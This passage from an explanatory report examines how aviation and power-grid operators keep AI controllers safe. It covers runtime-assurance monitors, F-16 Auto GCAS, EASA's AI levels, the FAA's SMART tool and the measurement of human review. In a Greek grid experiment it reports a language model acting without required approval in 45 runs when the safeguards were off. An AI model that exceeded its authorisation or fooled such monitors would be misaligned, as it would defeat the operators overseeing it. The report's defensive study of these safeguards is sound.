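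It is unclear how often grid agents fail like this. Al-Refai and colleagues found that all four fields they surveyed lack a standard way to evaluate whether agents are trustworthy and guarantees about how agents behave when conditions differ from those they were trained on. So a grid company that wanted to compare two agents would have to devise its own test.

### Three hours against a billion

General AI models have published reliability figures, but these use an unfamiliar unit, task length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In May 2026 the best models completed tasks of about three hours 80 percent of the time.

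Flight systems have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If we treat the 20 percent failure rate as a constant hazard over three hours, it comes to

$$\frac{-\ln 0.8}{3} \approx 0.074$$

failures per hour, or one every 13 hours or so. That is about 74 million times the limit for flight systems.

This ratio is striking but nearly meaningless. METR counts the hours a person would need for a task, which a model may finish or fail in minutes. A failed task usually means a program that does not work, whereas the aviation limit applies only to failures that would normally destroy the aircraft. The aviation figure is also calculated for a whole system, including its backups, rather than measured in a test. Perhaps most importantly, an autopilot repeats one narrow job, while METR's tasks vary and no autopilot could do any of them. On the other hand, test tasks tend to have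 clear instructions and a definite right answer, so work in a control room could well be harder.

Giving a model one narrow job and counting its errors would be more informative. Suppose it makes one decision a minute and any error would be a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 hours. That limit allows one error in 60,000 decisions. By the same reasoning as the $3/T$ bound, testers could support the claim that the model meets it with 180,000 error-free decisions, which is a practical number. If any error would be catastrophic, they would need 180 billion. Even the smaller test counts only if its cases resemble those the model will handle in service, and, as with other software, any change to the model restarts the count.

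## Can conventional safeguards make an unpredictable controller acceptable?

Engineers who cannot prove how a learned controller will behave can pair it with simpler components whose behavior they can prove. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks the controller during operation and switches to a simple backup before the controller's commands can do harm. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the American avionics maker Collins Aerospace, says that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly but that this will not affect safety.

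The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine. A simpler, trusted controller stayed ready to take over if the new one malfunctioned.

### A car driving at a wall

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a car driving toward a wall. A complex controller proposes how hard to accelerate or brake, and nobody needs to know how it decides. The monitor uses only the car's speed and its distance from the wall. The backup applies the brakes as hard as possible.

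The safe region contains every combination of distance and speed from which the backup can still stop the car in time. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has hit nothing yet, but it is outside the safe region because no controller can save it. If the car is at distance $d$ and can slow down at a rate $a$, its speed $v$ must satisfy

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

If $a$ is 8 metres per second squared and the wall is 50 metres away, the limit is about 28.3 metres per second, or 102 kilometres per hour.

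The switching rule checks the car's state one step ahead. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 28 metres per second, and the controller's command would hold that speed. A tenth of a second later the car would be 47.2 metres away, where the speed limit is 27.5 metres per second. The monitor therefore rejects the command and the backup brakes. A command that kept the car within the limit would have gone through unchanged. The backup can always stop the car because it takes over while the car is still inside the safe region. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the car never reaches the wall, whatever the controller outputs.

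There is no such simple formula for an aircraft among mountains. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's next position and check that it clears the ground and ends somewhere safe. Longer simulations are less accurate. Some newer designs make gentler corrections by calculating the safe command closest to the proposed one instead of switching to a backup.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex controller does not make the proof harder, and that engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they update the controller. But the proof depends on the model of the car. On an icy road, the brakes may slow the car only a fraction as much as the formula assumes.

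*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) turns the method into requirements for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. ASTM International, a standards body, first approved it in 2017. The standard adds a component that checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use it. Developers must build the monitor, the switch and the backup as rigorously as the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the complex controller may lack the usual development records. Engineers can then apply DO-178C to a few small programs that it suits.

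### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects fighter pilots from their own mistakes and blackouts. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

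Here the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. ASTM classes the pilot as an "unassured function" because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the monitor predicts a collision from precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a stored map of the terrain. The backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft to wings level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots knew this manoeuvre from training, which helped them accept the system.

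The developers ranked preventing collisions last among their three aims, after doing no harm and not interfering, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so, and they would then lose the protection altogether.

In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would regard as interference by having them dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that left before a recovery would scrape the ground, an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The student was losing about 900 feet a second, so for him 1.5 seconds meant roughly 1,350 feet. The system also does not intervene during landings or aerial refuelling, and pilots can choose smaller margins for low flying.

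Flying into the ground under control accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the total may now be higher. The rescued pilots must have left the system on.

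In tests that ended in 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the same reasoning as the $3/T$ bound, this supports an upper bound of about one failure in 560 pull-ups. That is reliable enough for a system that acts when the pilot would otherwise probably die, but an airliner with a learned controller would need a much more reliable safeguard.

### How many unsafe commands may the safeguard miss?

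Suppose that a learned controller gives an unsafe command once in 10,000 flight hours, and that any such command would destroy the aircraft unless the safeguard caught it. If the safeguard misses a share $m$ of these commands, meeting the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours requires

$$10^{-4} \times m \le 10^{-9} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \le 10^{-5}$$

The safeguard may miss at most one unsafe command in 100,000. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the crashes it targets, which means missing one in 50. With a safeguard that misses one in 50, the controller could give at most one unsafe command every 20 million hours.

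The problem looks manageable when engineers assess the controller and the safeguard separately. They could support the controller's rate of unsafe commands with 30,000 test hours in which it issues none. They could support the safeguard's failure rate with 300,000 simulator runs without a failure or, because the safeguard is simple, with a proof.

But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, as with redundant computers. Suppose that one unsafe command in 1,000 comes from a cause that also blinds the monitor. The aircraft then crashes at a rate of at least

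$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

per hour, or once in 10 million hours. This is a hundred times too often, even if the monitor catches every other unsafe command.

A single fault can disable both a controller and its safeguards. On Air France 447, the same faulty speed readings disconnected the autopilot and removed some of the flight controls' built-in limits. The F-16's developers worried that a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so they added hardware and software checks that keep the system from acting on bad data. These checks stop Auto GCAS from causing a crash, but they also leave the pilot without its protection until the fault clears.

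To meet the target, shared causes must account for no more than one unsafe command in 100,000. To show this from flight experience, engineers would have to observe 300,000 unsafe commands without finding a single shared cause. At one unsafe command every 10,000 hours, that would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole aircraft directly. Runtime assurance therefore leaves the hardest part of the claim to engineering judgment. Engineers can give the monitor its own sensors and power supply and search for common causes, as they do for conventional systems. But they have less practice at predicting which unusual conditions would cause a neural network and its monitor to fail at the same time.

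False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 360 million checks in 10,000 hours. If it wrongly intervenes once in a million checks, it will do so about every 28 hours, or 360 times for each real unsafe command. Designers can prevent an AI controller from switching off its monitor, but every needless manoeuvre still carries some risk. ASTM advises designers to set the monitor's threshold so that the rate of false alarms is acceptable, but wider safety margins usually cause more of them.

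### Simulating an action on the grid first

For the grid, the natural monitor is a program that simulates each proposed action before anyone carries it out. Suppose three lines connect a power plant to a city. Each can carry 600 megawatts, and together they are carrying 1,000. An AI agent proposes to disconnect one of them for repairs. The simulation shows 500 megawatts on each remaining line, which is within the limit. The program then tests the N−1 rule by removing another line. The last line would have to carry all 1,000 megawatts, so the program rejects the proposal. If the plant first cut its output to 600 megawatts, the same proposal would pass.

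Protective relays would remain as a second safeguard. They trip without input from the control room, so a mistaken agent could not stop them unless it could change their settings. But relays mainly protect equipment, so an agent that overloaded the lines could cause a blackout even if every relay worked correctly.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos built part of such a safeguard for a grid company's control room (*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, 2026). Their language model works on a computer model of the Greek grid and cannot operate equipment on the real one. It can only request tools from a list of nine, including tools that retrieve measurements or simulate the loss of a line. A conventional program checks that the tool is on the list and the request is valid, stops the language model after five steps, and holds some requests until an operator approves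 them.

The language model also cannot give the operator numbers of its own. It refers to each result by a label, such as F1, and the program fills in the value. If the model writes a number itself, the program withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

The researchers ran the same language model through 118 tasks three times with these checks and three times without them.

| | With the checks | Without |
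|---|---|---|
| Runs that took an action without the required approval | 0 | 45 |
| Answers in which the evidence supported every number | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Right tool chosen in ordinary tasks | 180 of 186 | 177 of 186 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 |

The model chose tools about equally well in both cases, so the improvement came almost entirely from the conventional software around it. The checks held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs where researchers tried to trick the model into breaking the rules. The checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

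Statistically, the breach rate could still be as high as about one in 470 runs, even though none occurred in 1,416 runs. The program is ordinary code that others can inspect, which is better evidence than the number of clean runs, but Mylonas and colleagues have not formally verified it.

None of their rules rejects an action because a simulation shows an overload. The researchers mention another design, eGridGPT, that checks a language model's output in simulation, but they found no description of it blocking any output. Some entries in the French competitions tested their actions this way, though only on a simulated grid.

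A simulation check is also only as reliable as its model of the grid. The Greek prototype divides the measured national demand equally among 20 points on the network. That is good enough for testing the rules, but the results are little help in identifying which real lines are close to their limits. The prototype also calculates only where the grid would settle after a change, and a real grid can collapse before it settles. Before the Iberian blackout, a simulation that assumed every Spanish power plant was following the voltage rules would have shown a larger safety margin than the grid actually had.

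Wrong data can also make an agent and its safeguard fail together. If the agent plans from a wrong record of a switch, a simulation that uses the same record will approve the plan.

### Somewhere safe to go

The car has an ideal backup because it stays safe once it has stopped. An airliner can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the backup could fly the aircraft in a safe circle, but this works only while the fuel lasts. The safe region therefore has to account for fuel, and a pilot or an automatic system still has to land the aircraft. A certified automatic landing system could do this, but the backup would then no longer be simple.

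The ASTM standard lets designers rely on runtime assurance only in conditions where a monitor can detect the danger and a backup can deal with it. Auto GCAS, for example, will not start a recovery if the F-16 is flying too slowly, and warns the pilot instead. The standard also describes a case where the backup takes over on time but the safeguard still fails because the backup can't keep the aircraft within its limits.

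Finding a safe state is harder on the grid, because shutting the grid down would cause the blackout that the safeguard is supposed to prevent. If an agent proposes a cheaper way to divide demand among power plants, the safeguard can reject the plan and leave things as they are. But when lines are already overloading one after another, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. The safeguard could hand control to the operators, but they might have only seconds to act, which is the kind of sudden handover Bainbridge warned about.

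Runtime assurance is therefore most convincing when a conventional controller can already keep the system safe and the learned one only makes it cheaper or smoother to run, because the backup doesn't have to match the learned controller's performance. It's much less convincing when people want AI because no conventional controller can do the job. There may then be nothing reliable to switch to.

### Bad decisions within safe limits

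A safeguard can also catch only the mistakes that its designers know how to measure. For example, a monitor could check a neural network that finds runways in camera images by comparing its answer with a satellite position and a stored map. The monitor could reject a runway that is 200 metres out of place, but it might miss an error of five metres. If the satellite position and map were accurate enough to reveal the smaller error, the aircraft would have little need for the camera.

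An unmanned cargo aircraft could likewise avoid every mountain and still deliver its cargo to the wrong airport. A grid controller that cuts power to districts too readily would pass a check for overloads alone. Designers can add rules against bad choices they foresee, but they face the same difficulty as in writing a complete reward function. ASTM tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for designing the complex controller well.

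In the main tests of the Greek experiment, the language model made mistakes of this kind in 11 of 310 ordinary runs, choosing the wrong tool or the wrong request without breaking any rule. In one run, it retrieved the forecast of generation instead of the forecast of demand. In others, it simulated the grid one hour earlier or later than requested. Every number was genuine and labelled, so a careful operator could have spotted the error, although the students in Skitka's experiment often ignored accurate gauges. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test next whether control-room operators notice when the model has used the wrong source.

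## On what terms is AI being admitted to aviation and grid control?

In the Greek prototype, the language model's answer goes to an operator, who decides what to do. By the end of 2026, regulators and grid companies were allowing AI into real operations on much the same condition, that it may predict and recommend but a person decides. Conventional automation is allowed to do more. A protective relay trips without human approval, and pilots must follow a collision-avoidance command even when a controller contradicts it.

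### Europe's levels

EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies AI by what is left for people to do. The scheme has three main levels, plus a level 0 for background programs with no link to a decision. EASA (2026) described the scheme to Asian and Pacific regulators at a conference in September.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it | Sorting old safety reports |
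| 1 | Helps someone gather information, analyse it or decide | Decide and act | Suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot |
| 2 | Makes some decisions and carries them out | Oversee it and step in if necessary | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3 | Operates largely by itself | Little or nothing at the time | An unmanned cargo aircraft that nobody is watching |

The levels describe who acts, not how dangerous a mistake would be. A level 1 program that points a pilot to the wrong runway could do far more harm than a level 2 program that adjusts the cabin temperature. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on both the risk and how heavily people rely on the system.

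On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for learned systems at levels 1 and 2, with level 3 left for later. The draft builds on EASA's 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which had no legal force but showed developers what to expect.

Under this approach, a developer first defines the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a program that finds runways in camera images, the domain might cover distances, approach angles, weather, light and types of runway. The developer then has to show that the data represent those conditions. A good average score does not show this. If a share $w_k$ of the test pictures comes from condition $k$, and the program fails on a share $e_k$ of those, its overall error rate is

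$$e = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Suppose snow-covered runways make up one test picture in 1,000 and the program fails on all of them. Those failures add only a tenth of a percentage point to its overall error rate, but an airline in northern Norway would face such runways all winter.

EASA calls the rest of the evidence learning assurance. Developers document how they chose and labelled the data, how they trained the model, and how it performed on examples not used in training. They also test whether small disturbances change its output. This record replaces the links between requirements and code that DO-178C requires and a neural network can't provide. Like compliance with DO-178C, it does not give a failure rate.

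The developer must also design a workable job for the person. Users need to know the system's purpose and limits, and they need training, alerts and a way to override it. At level 2, where the person and the AI share the work, the developer has to settle who has authority at each moment. EASA warned the conference that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Under one of EASA's principles, an AI tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it. If they do verify it that way, the tool may not need qualification. An engineer who uses AI to draft a list of possible faults, then derives the list again by another method, needs less evidence about the AI than one who just reads the draft and signs it.

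NPA 2025-07 is generic, so it still has to be fitted to the rules for pilots, airlines, aircraft makers and everyone else. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. EASA intended to publish a second proposal in 2026 that would start on this. The list of recent work it presented in September included a June draft of the guidance's third version, but no second proposal. In the meantime, EASA can write its expectations for AI into individual certification projects.

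Some companies have already changed what they build because they expect these demands. EASA reported in 2024 that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based AI, in which people write down the facts and rules the system uses, because of high safety standards.

### The FAA and its own tool

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA plans to work within the existing certification system and start with low-risk uses. It also distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. Engineers can test a fixed network and give it a version number, but a network that keeps adjusting its parameters may no longer be the one the regulator approved.

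The largest American introduction of AI in aviation so far is an air traffic planning program, the Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), rather than a system on board aircraft. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, previously sold AI software to airline dispatchers and has a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to reduce delays, not to improve safety. Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, explains that it uses machine learning to make predictions and does not generate text.

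Suppose thunderstorms are likely to close part of a busy route at 5 p.m. SMART predicts that too many flights will try to use the remaining gap. It might recommend that one flight leave ten minutes earlier and another take a route further south. Staff at a 24-hour centre review the recommendations before sending them on, and the local air traffic facility can accept or decline them. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in October that the FAA would also give airlines recommendations on their own schedules but did not intend to "nationalise" those schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026).

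A poor recommendation from SMART would normally waste time and fuel. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, with the collision-avoidance system as a backup. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR this was why he was not worried about the tool going out of control, although he doubted it would do much about the shortage of controllers. SMART could still affect safety indirectly. If it regularly sent too much traffic through one sector, controllers there would have less time for each aircraft.

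These modest stakes help explain why the FAA introduced SMART so quickly. The Transportation Department chose the supplier in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Limited operation began on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington. "We slow roll this," Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that day. Seven weeks later, on 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 US centres that control high-altitude traffic, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026).

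The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control, so it was approving SMART for its own use. Officials say they tested SMART in phases and trained employees before expanding it. But the controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool and could not judge the effect on its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). This is at the least a missed opportunity, because the British controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield watched knew where their tools went wrong, and American controllers would probably be the first to notice SMART's weak spots.

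Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National Airport, was sceptical about introducing SMART, the AI air traffic tool, at the Washington airports, where 67 people had died in a collision less than two years earlier. Bedford spoke to him, and on 2 October Beyer described "a good conversation" that had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. A week later, lawmakers wrote to the FAA asking it to suspend SMART, citing concerns about testing and oversight. The FAA went ahead with the expansion after that request, according to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*.

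### What the Washington phase can show

The FAA says SMART helped reroute about 180 flights during the Washington phase, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* cites an FAA example in which a flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes.

The savings across the 180 flights total 30 hours of flying. Those flights averaged fewer than four a day over the 50 days before the expansion, at airports that together handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings daily. Some of them might have got a shorter route anyway, because dispatchers and controllers were rerouting traffic around storms long before SMART. A fairer test would be to switch the recommendations off on randomly chosen days and compare the delays.

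The sample is also too small to reveal much about errors. Even if all 180 changes were sound, the reasoning behind the $3/T$ bound would allow for an error rate as high as one bad recommendation in 60. That rate may be tolerable in a time-saving tool whose errors waste only a little time, but not in a tool that keeps aircraft apart. The results would also be more informative with the number of recommendations that reviewers rejected.

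On 13 November, three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA stopped flights from taking off across the United States for about five hours. *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that airlines had cancelled about 4,000 flights by seven that evening. Some people suspected SMART, and its maker quickly denied any connection. The FAA also ruled it out and pointed to ageing equipment, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said that an update to the network connecting air traffic control had caused a reboot and a crash.

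All of this suggests that SMART was not at fault. But the early accounts came from the FAA, the supplier and unnamed sources, not from independent investigators. An organisation that introduces a new system quickly should expect people to suspect that system when something else breaks, and will need someone outside the organisation to clear it.

DLR, the German aerospace research centre, has also run trials of a more ambitious system, a digital controller that would take over part of a human controller's work instead of only advising on traffic plans. Under EASA's scheme, a program that made such decisions while a person supervised would be at level 2. If it replaced one member of a team, it would revive the argument about the flight engineer, and somebody would have to show that the remaining controller could cope when the program failed.

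### Advice for the grid

Grid companies have no regulator that certifies their control-room software, and nothing like EASA's levels. The terms for AI come mostly from their own caution and from voluntary guidance.

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations that included a survey of 47 industry respondents. Of these, 97 percent said that such tools need people to keep them working properly, but only about half said they would know when a tool had given a bad answer.

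The sample was so small that, even if NERC had drawn the 47 at random, the margin of error on "about half" would be about 14 percentage points either way. The first question was also about maintaining the tools rather than checking each recommendation. But the second answer is a problem for relying on people as the main safeguard, because a person can stop a bad recommendation only by recognising it.

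The most advanced use of AI in the survey was load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will use, and the least advanced was writing switching orders, which list the steps for disconnecting equipment before a repair. This ranking is sensible because a company can check each forecast against the next day's demand and soon learn if the program is getting worse. Operators also hold reserves because every forecast is a little wrong. An error in a switching order may stay hidden until a worker touches a live line.

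The Texas grid operator ERCOT serves more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools already in use. One forecasts how full batteries are and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other flags unusual jumps in market prices. ERCOT hopes AI will do much more, including speeding up decisions when the grid is under stress. It thinks language models could support engineers but are unreliable for critical work, because their answers are probabilistic and they have a weak grasp of physical principles.

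ERCOT expects experienced engineers to hesitate over recommendations they can't follow, and discusses ways to explain a model's output. One method is SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Suppose that a program forecasts demand from the temperature and the hour. Without knowing either, it would predict 50 gigawatts. Knowing only that the day is hot, it would predict 58, knowing only that it is five in the afternoon, 54, and knowing both, 66. SHAP averages what each input adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

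$$\phi_{\text{heat}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(58-50)+(66-54)\right] = 10$$

$$\phi_{\text{hour}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(54-50)+(66-58)\right] = 6$$

The two shares add up to the 16 gigawatts by which the forecast exceeds the starting point. An engineer who saw 10 gigawatts of extra demand attributed to heat on a mild day would know something was wrong, perhaps a broken thermometer. The method is less helpful when the inputs are correct but the program has learned a poor rule, because it would divide up a wrong forecast just as neatly. Explanations can also make people check less, as they did with Sadler's pilots.

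In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from several other countries issued voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers and pumps. The guidance advises companies not to let language models make safety decisions. It also advises them to keep people accountable for what the AI does, make sure they can run the equipment without it, and watch for staff losing the skills they would need if it failed.

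All these conditions concern one company and its own tool, but a grid connects many companies. In a simulation by RAND, an American research institute, grid performance slipped as more operators adopted AI. That result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and real operators might adapt. Still, the combined result can be bad even when every operator approves a reasonable recommendation. Suppose that a line has 300 megawatts of spare capacity and that ten companies use similar programs. Each program detects the spare capacity and recommends sending 50 megawatts over the line. Each operator checks that 50 is less than 300 and agrees, but together they add 500 megawatts, which is 200 more than the line can take.

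Careful review by each of the ten operators would not prevent this unless they could see one another's plans. The companies around Niagara in 1965 had a similar problem with relays and solved it by coordinating the settings. To do the same with learned programs, companies would have to test them together and repeat the tests whenever any company updated its program.

### Two routes through the EU's AI Act

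The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. It treats electricity and aviation differently.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing or operating the electricity supply. A program that protects the grid from overloads could well qualify, but an ordinary load forecast probably would not, even though a bad forecast could leave operators short of reserves. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design it so that people can oversee it. Under the Act, those people should also stay aware of automation bias.

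The maker of an AI system for the grid normally checks its own compliance, and no outside body approves the result. The rules it must meet were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. At the end of 2026, European grid companies were therefore still buying AI that did not yet have to meet these rules.

The EU AI Act mostly leaves the regulation of AI in aviation to aviation law. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response. Aircraft makers will therefore face rules shaped by the Act during certification, when they have to convince a regulator before anyone flies. When those rules take effect depends on how soon EASA finishes its proposals and the Commission adopts them.

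Grid control thus requires only a light check of AI and has a date for admitting it, while aviation's check is stricter and no date is firm. The two industries' older automation shows a similar gap, but the gap is harder to justify for AI. Grid companies can tolerate frequent relay errors because each one usually affects a single grid element, whereas an AI program that advises a whole control room can affect many at once.

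### Does the person still decide?

There are good reasons to require a person to decide. People often know things that are missing from the data, such as that a sector's controller is still in training. SMART's recommendations mostly concern flights that have not left yet, so a reviewer has minutes to think, unlike an operator watching power lines overload. Someone also remains answerable for the decision.

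The arrangement also lets a company gather evidence by recording what the AI recommended, what the person chose and how it turned out. BEA gathered similar evidence from automatic landings in clear weather. If the person and the AI disagree, the company can investigate which was right. It can also withdraw the AI without rebuilding its operations.

The main objection to relying on human approval, which NERC raises in its own white paper, is that approval becomes routine. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer handles 40 in a shift, the reviewer will meet one error about every 25 shifts. On the other shifts, accepting every recommendation unchecked has the same result as checking carefully, so the reviewer has a reason to spend less time checking as the weeks pass.

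How much this matters depends on what the safety argument assumes. If a share $e$ of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and get through is

$$e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose an early version is wrong once in 20 recommendations and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors. One recommendation in 200 is then an error that gets through. A later version is wrong once in 1,000, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20 percent of the errors, so one recommendation in 1,250 is an error that gets through. If the remaining errors are no more serious than the old ones, the operation has become safer even though its reviewers are much less vigilant.

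So routine approval becomes dangerous when the company keeps claiming the old catch rate. It would then expect one bad recommendation in 10,000, when the true figure would be eight times higher. Worse, it might use the claim to justify giving the tool a riskier job.

A larger workload could have the same effect even on conscientious reviewers. With four flights a day, reviewers have plenty of time to examine each change. The FAA handles about 45,000 flights a day. If SMART recommended a change to one in 20, and ten people were reviewing at any time, they would have about six and a half minutes for each. If it recommended a change to half of them, they would have under 40 seconds, even though the rule would still require a person to review every recommendation.

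Regulators let relays and collision avoidance act alone because people were too slow or had worse information, and because engineers could work out what the devices would do in untested cases. SMART meets neither condition, since its reviewers have time and nobody can derive its next recommendation from a written rule. These differences weaken the argument that regulators should drop the pretence and let good AI act alone too, even though a person's freedom to overrule the machine contributed to the Überlingen disaster.

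A better approach is to apply EASA's principle about verified tools strictly and give a company credit for human review only if it has measured how well the review works. If reviewers approve nearly everything after a glance, the tool is in effect making the decisions and should meet the standard for a tool that works unchecked. EASA already suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Measuring the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch would be the most direct way to answer.

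Airport security shows one way to measure how often reviewers catch errors. X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag, then display a notice that it was a test. This keeps screeners attentive and gives managers a catch rate. A traffic-planning centre or a grid control room could plant wrong recommendations in the same way and use software to cancel any that reviewers approve. To support a claim that reviewers miss no more than one error in 100, they would need to catch about 300 planted errors in a row. That is feasible for a national centre, though slow for a small utility.

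The test has to use the kinds of mistake the tool really makes. Reviewers would easily catch a recommendation to send a flight to the wrong continent, so catching it would prove nothing. The Greek language model's errors, such as a simulation of the wrong hour in which every number is genuine, would make better tests. But the company can only plant kinds of error that somebody has already noticed, and reviewers who catch all of those may still approve a new kind that looks like a sensible plan.

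## Do people extend their trust in automation to AI?

Planted errors can show how closely reviewers check a tool, but most people who depend on AI in aircraft and grids will never review its work. Surveys and experiments can partly show whether these people's trust in older automation carries over to AI. Whether it should carry over depends on the machines, and no survey can settle that. Most of the research concerns aircraft, so the evidence on grids is thin.

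### What passengers say

In 2017 the Swiss bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people about pilotless airliners. According to Swissinfo, 54 percent said they were unlikely to take such a flight and 17 percent said they were likely to. UBS thought pilotless flying might cut fares by a tenth, but about half of the respondents said they wouldn't take a pilotless flight even if the ticket were cheaper. Mogg reports in *Pilotless planes?* that 27 percent of Americans were willing to fly without a pilot, compared with 13 percent of French and German respondents. People aged 18 to 34 objected least.

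Pilots' unions have since commissioned surveys with more lopsided results. The Australian pilots' union AIPA (2023) reported that 89 percent of 1,022 adults would feel less safe with one pilot at the controls instead of two or more. An article in Fortune (2024) by a representative of the pilots' union ALPA reported that nearly 80 percent of adults in the United States said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe.

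These figures don't show that opposition has grown since 2017, because the questions were different, and people who feel less safe on a plane may still board it. Many people who told pollsters they would avoid the 737 MAX probably flew on it later. Most people would also expect two pilots to be safer than one if a pollster asked them to compare the two, and the unions had an interest in the answer.

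Passengers are more supportive of AI that doesn't replace people. *Passenger perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in airline operations*, a 2025 study that surveyed 320 airline passengers in Spain, found strong support for using AI to reduce delays and improve security, but scepticism about replacing pilots and about automated rerouting. The FAA's SMART tool also recommends new routes, but people approve them first, which may matter to passengers.

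In *Passenger acceptance of AI-controlled flight operations*, Durmuşçelebi (2026) studied what makes people willing to fly on an aircraft that AI controls. The study used a statistical model of 258 people's answers to estimate how strongly their ratings of trust, risk, usefulness and ease of use predicted their intention to fly. Usefulness was the strongest predictor. People who trusted the technology more rated it as more useful and less risky. Ease of use made no real difference, which makes sense because a passenger has nothing to operate.

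The model can't show which attitude came first. Someone who already likes the idea of AI-controlled flight may rate it as trustworthy and useful for that reason. None of the respondents could have had experience with an AI-controlled airliner, so their answers probably reflect what they think of AI in general.

In a December 2025 YouGov survey, only 18 percent of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72 percent would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. Yet 34 percent said they used AI frequently, so at least 16 percent must use it often without trusting it to make decisions or take actions. Frequent use is therefore poor evidence of trust in AI, as it is with the power grid.

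### The computer or the pilot beside it?

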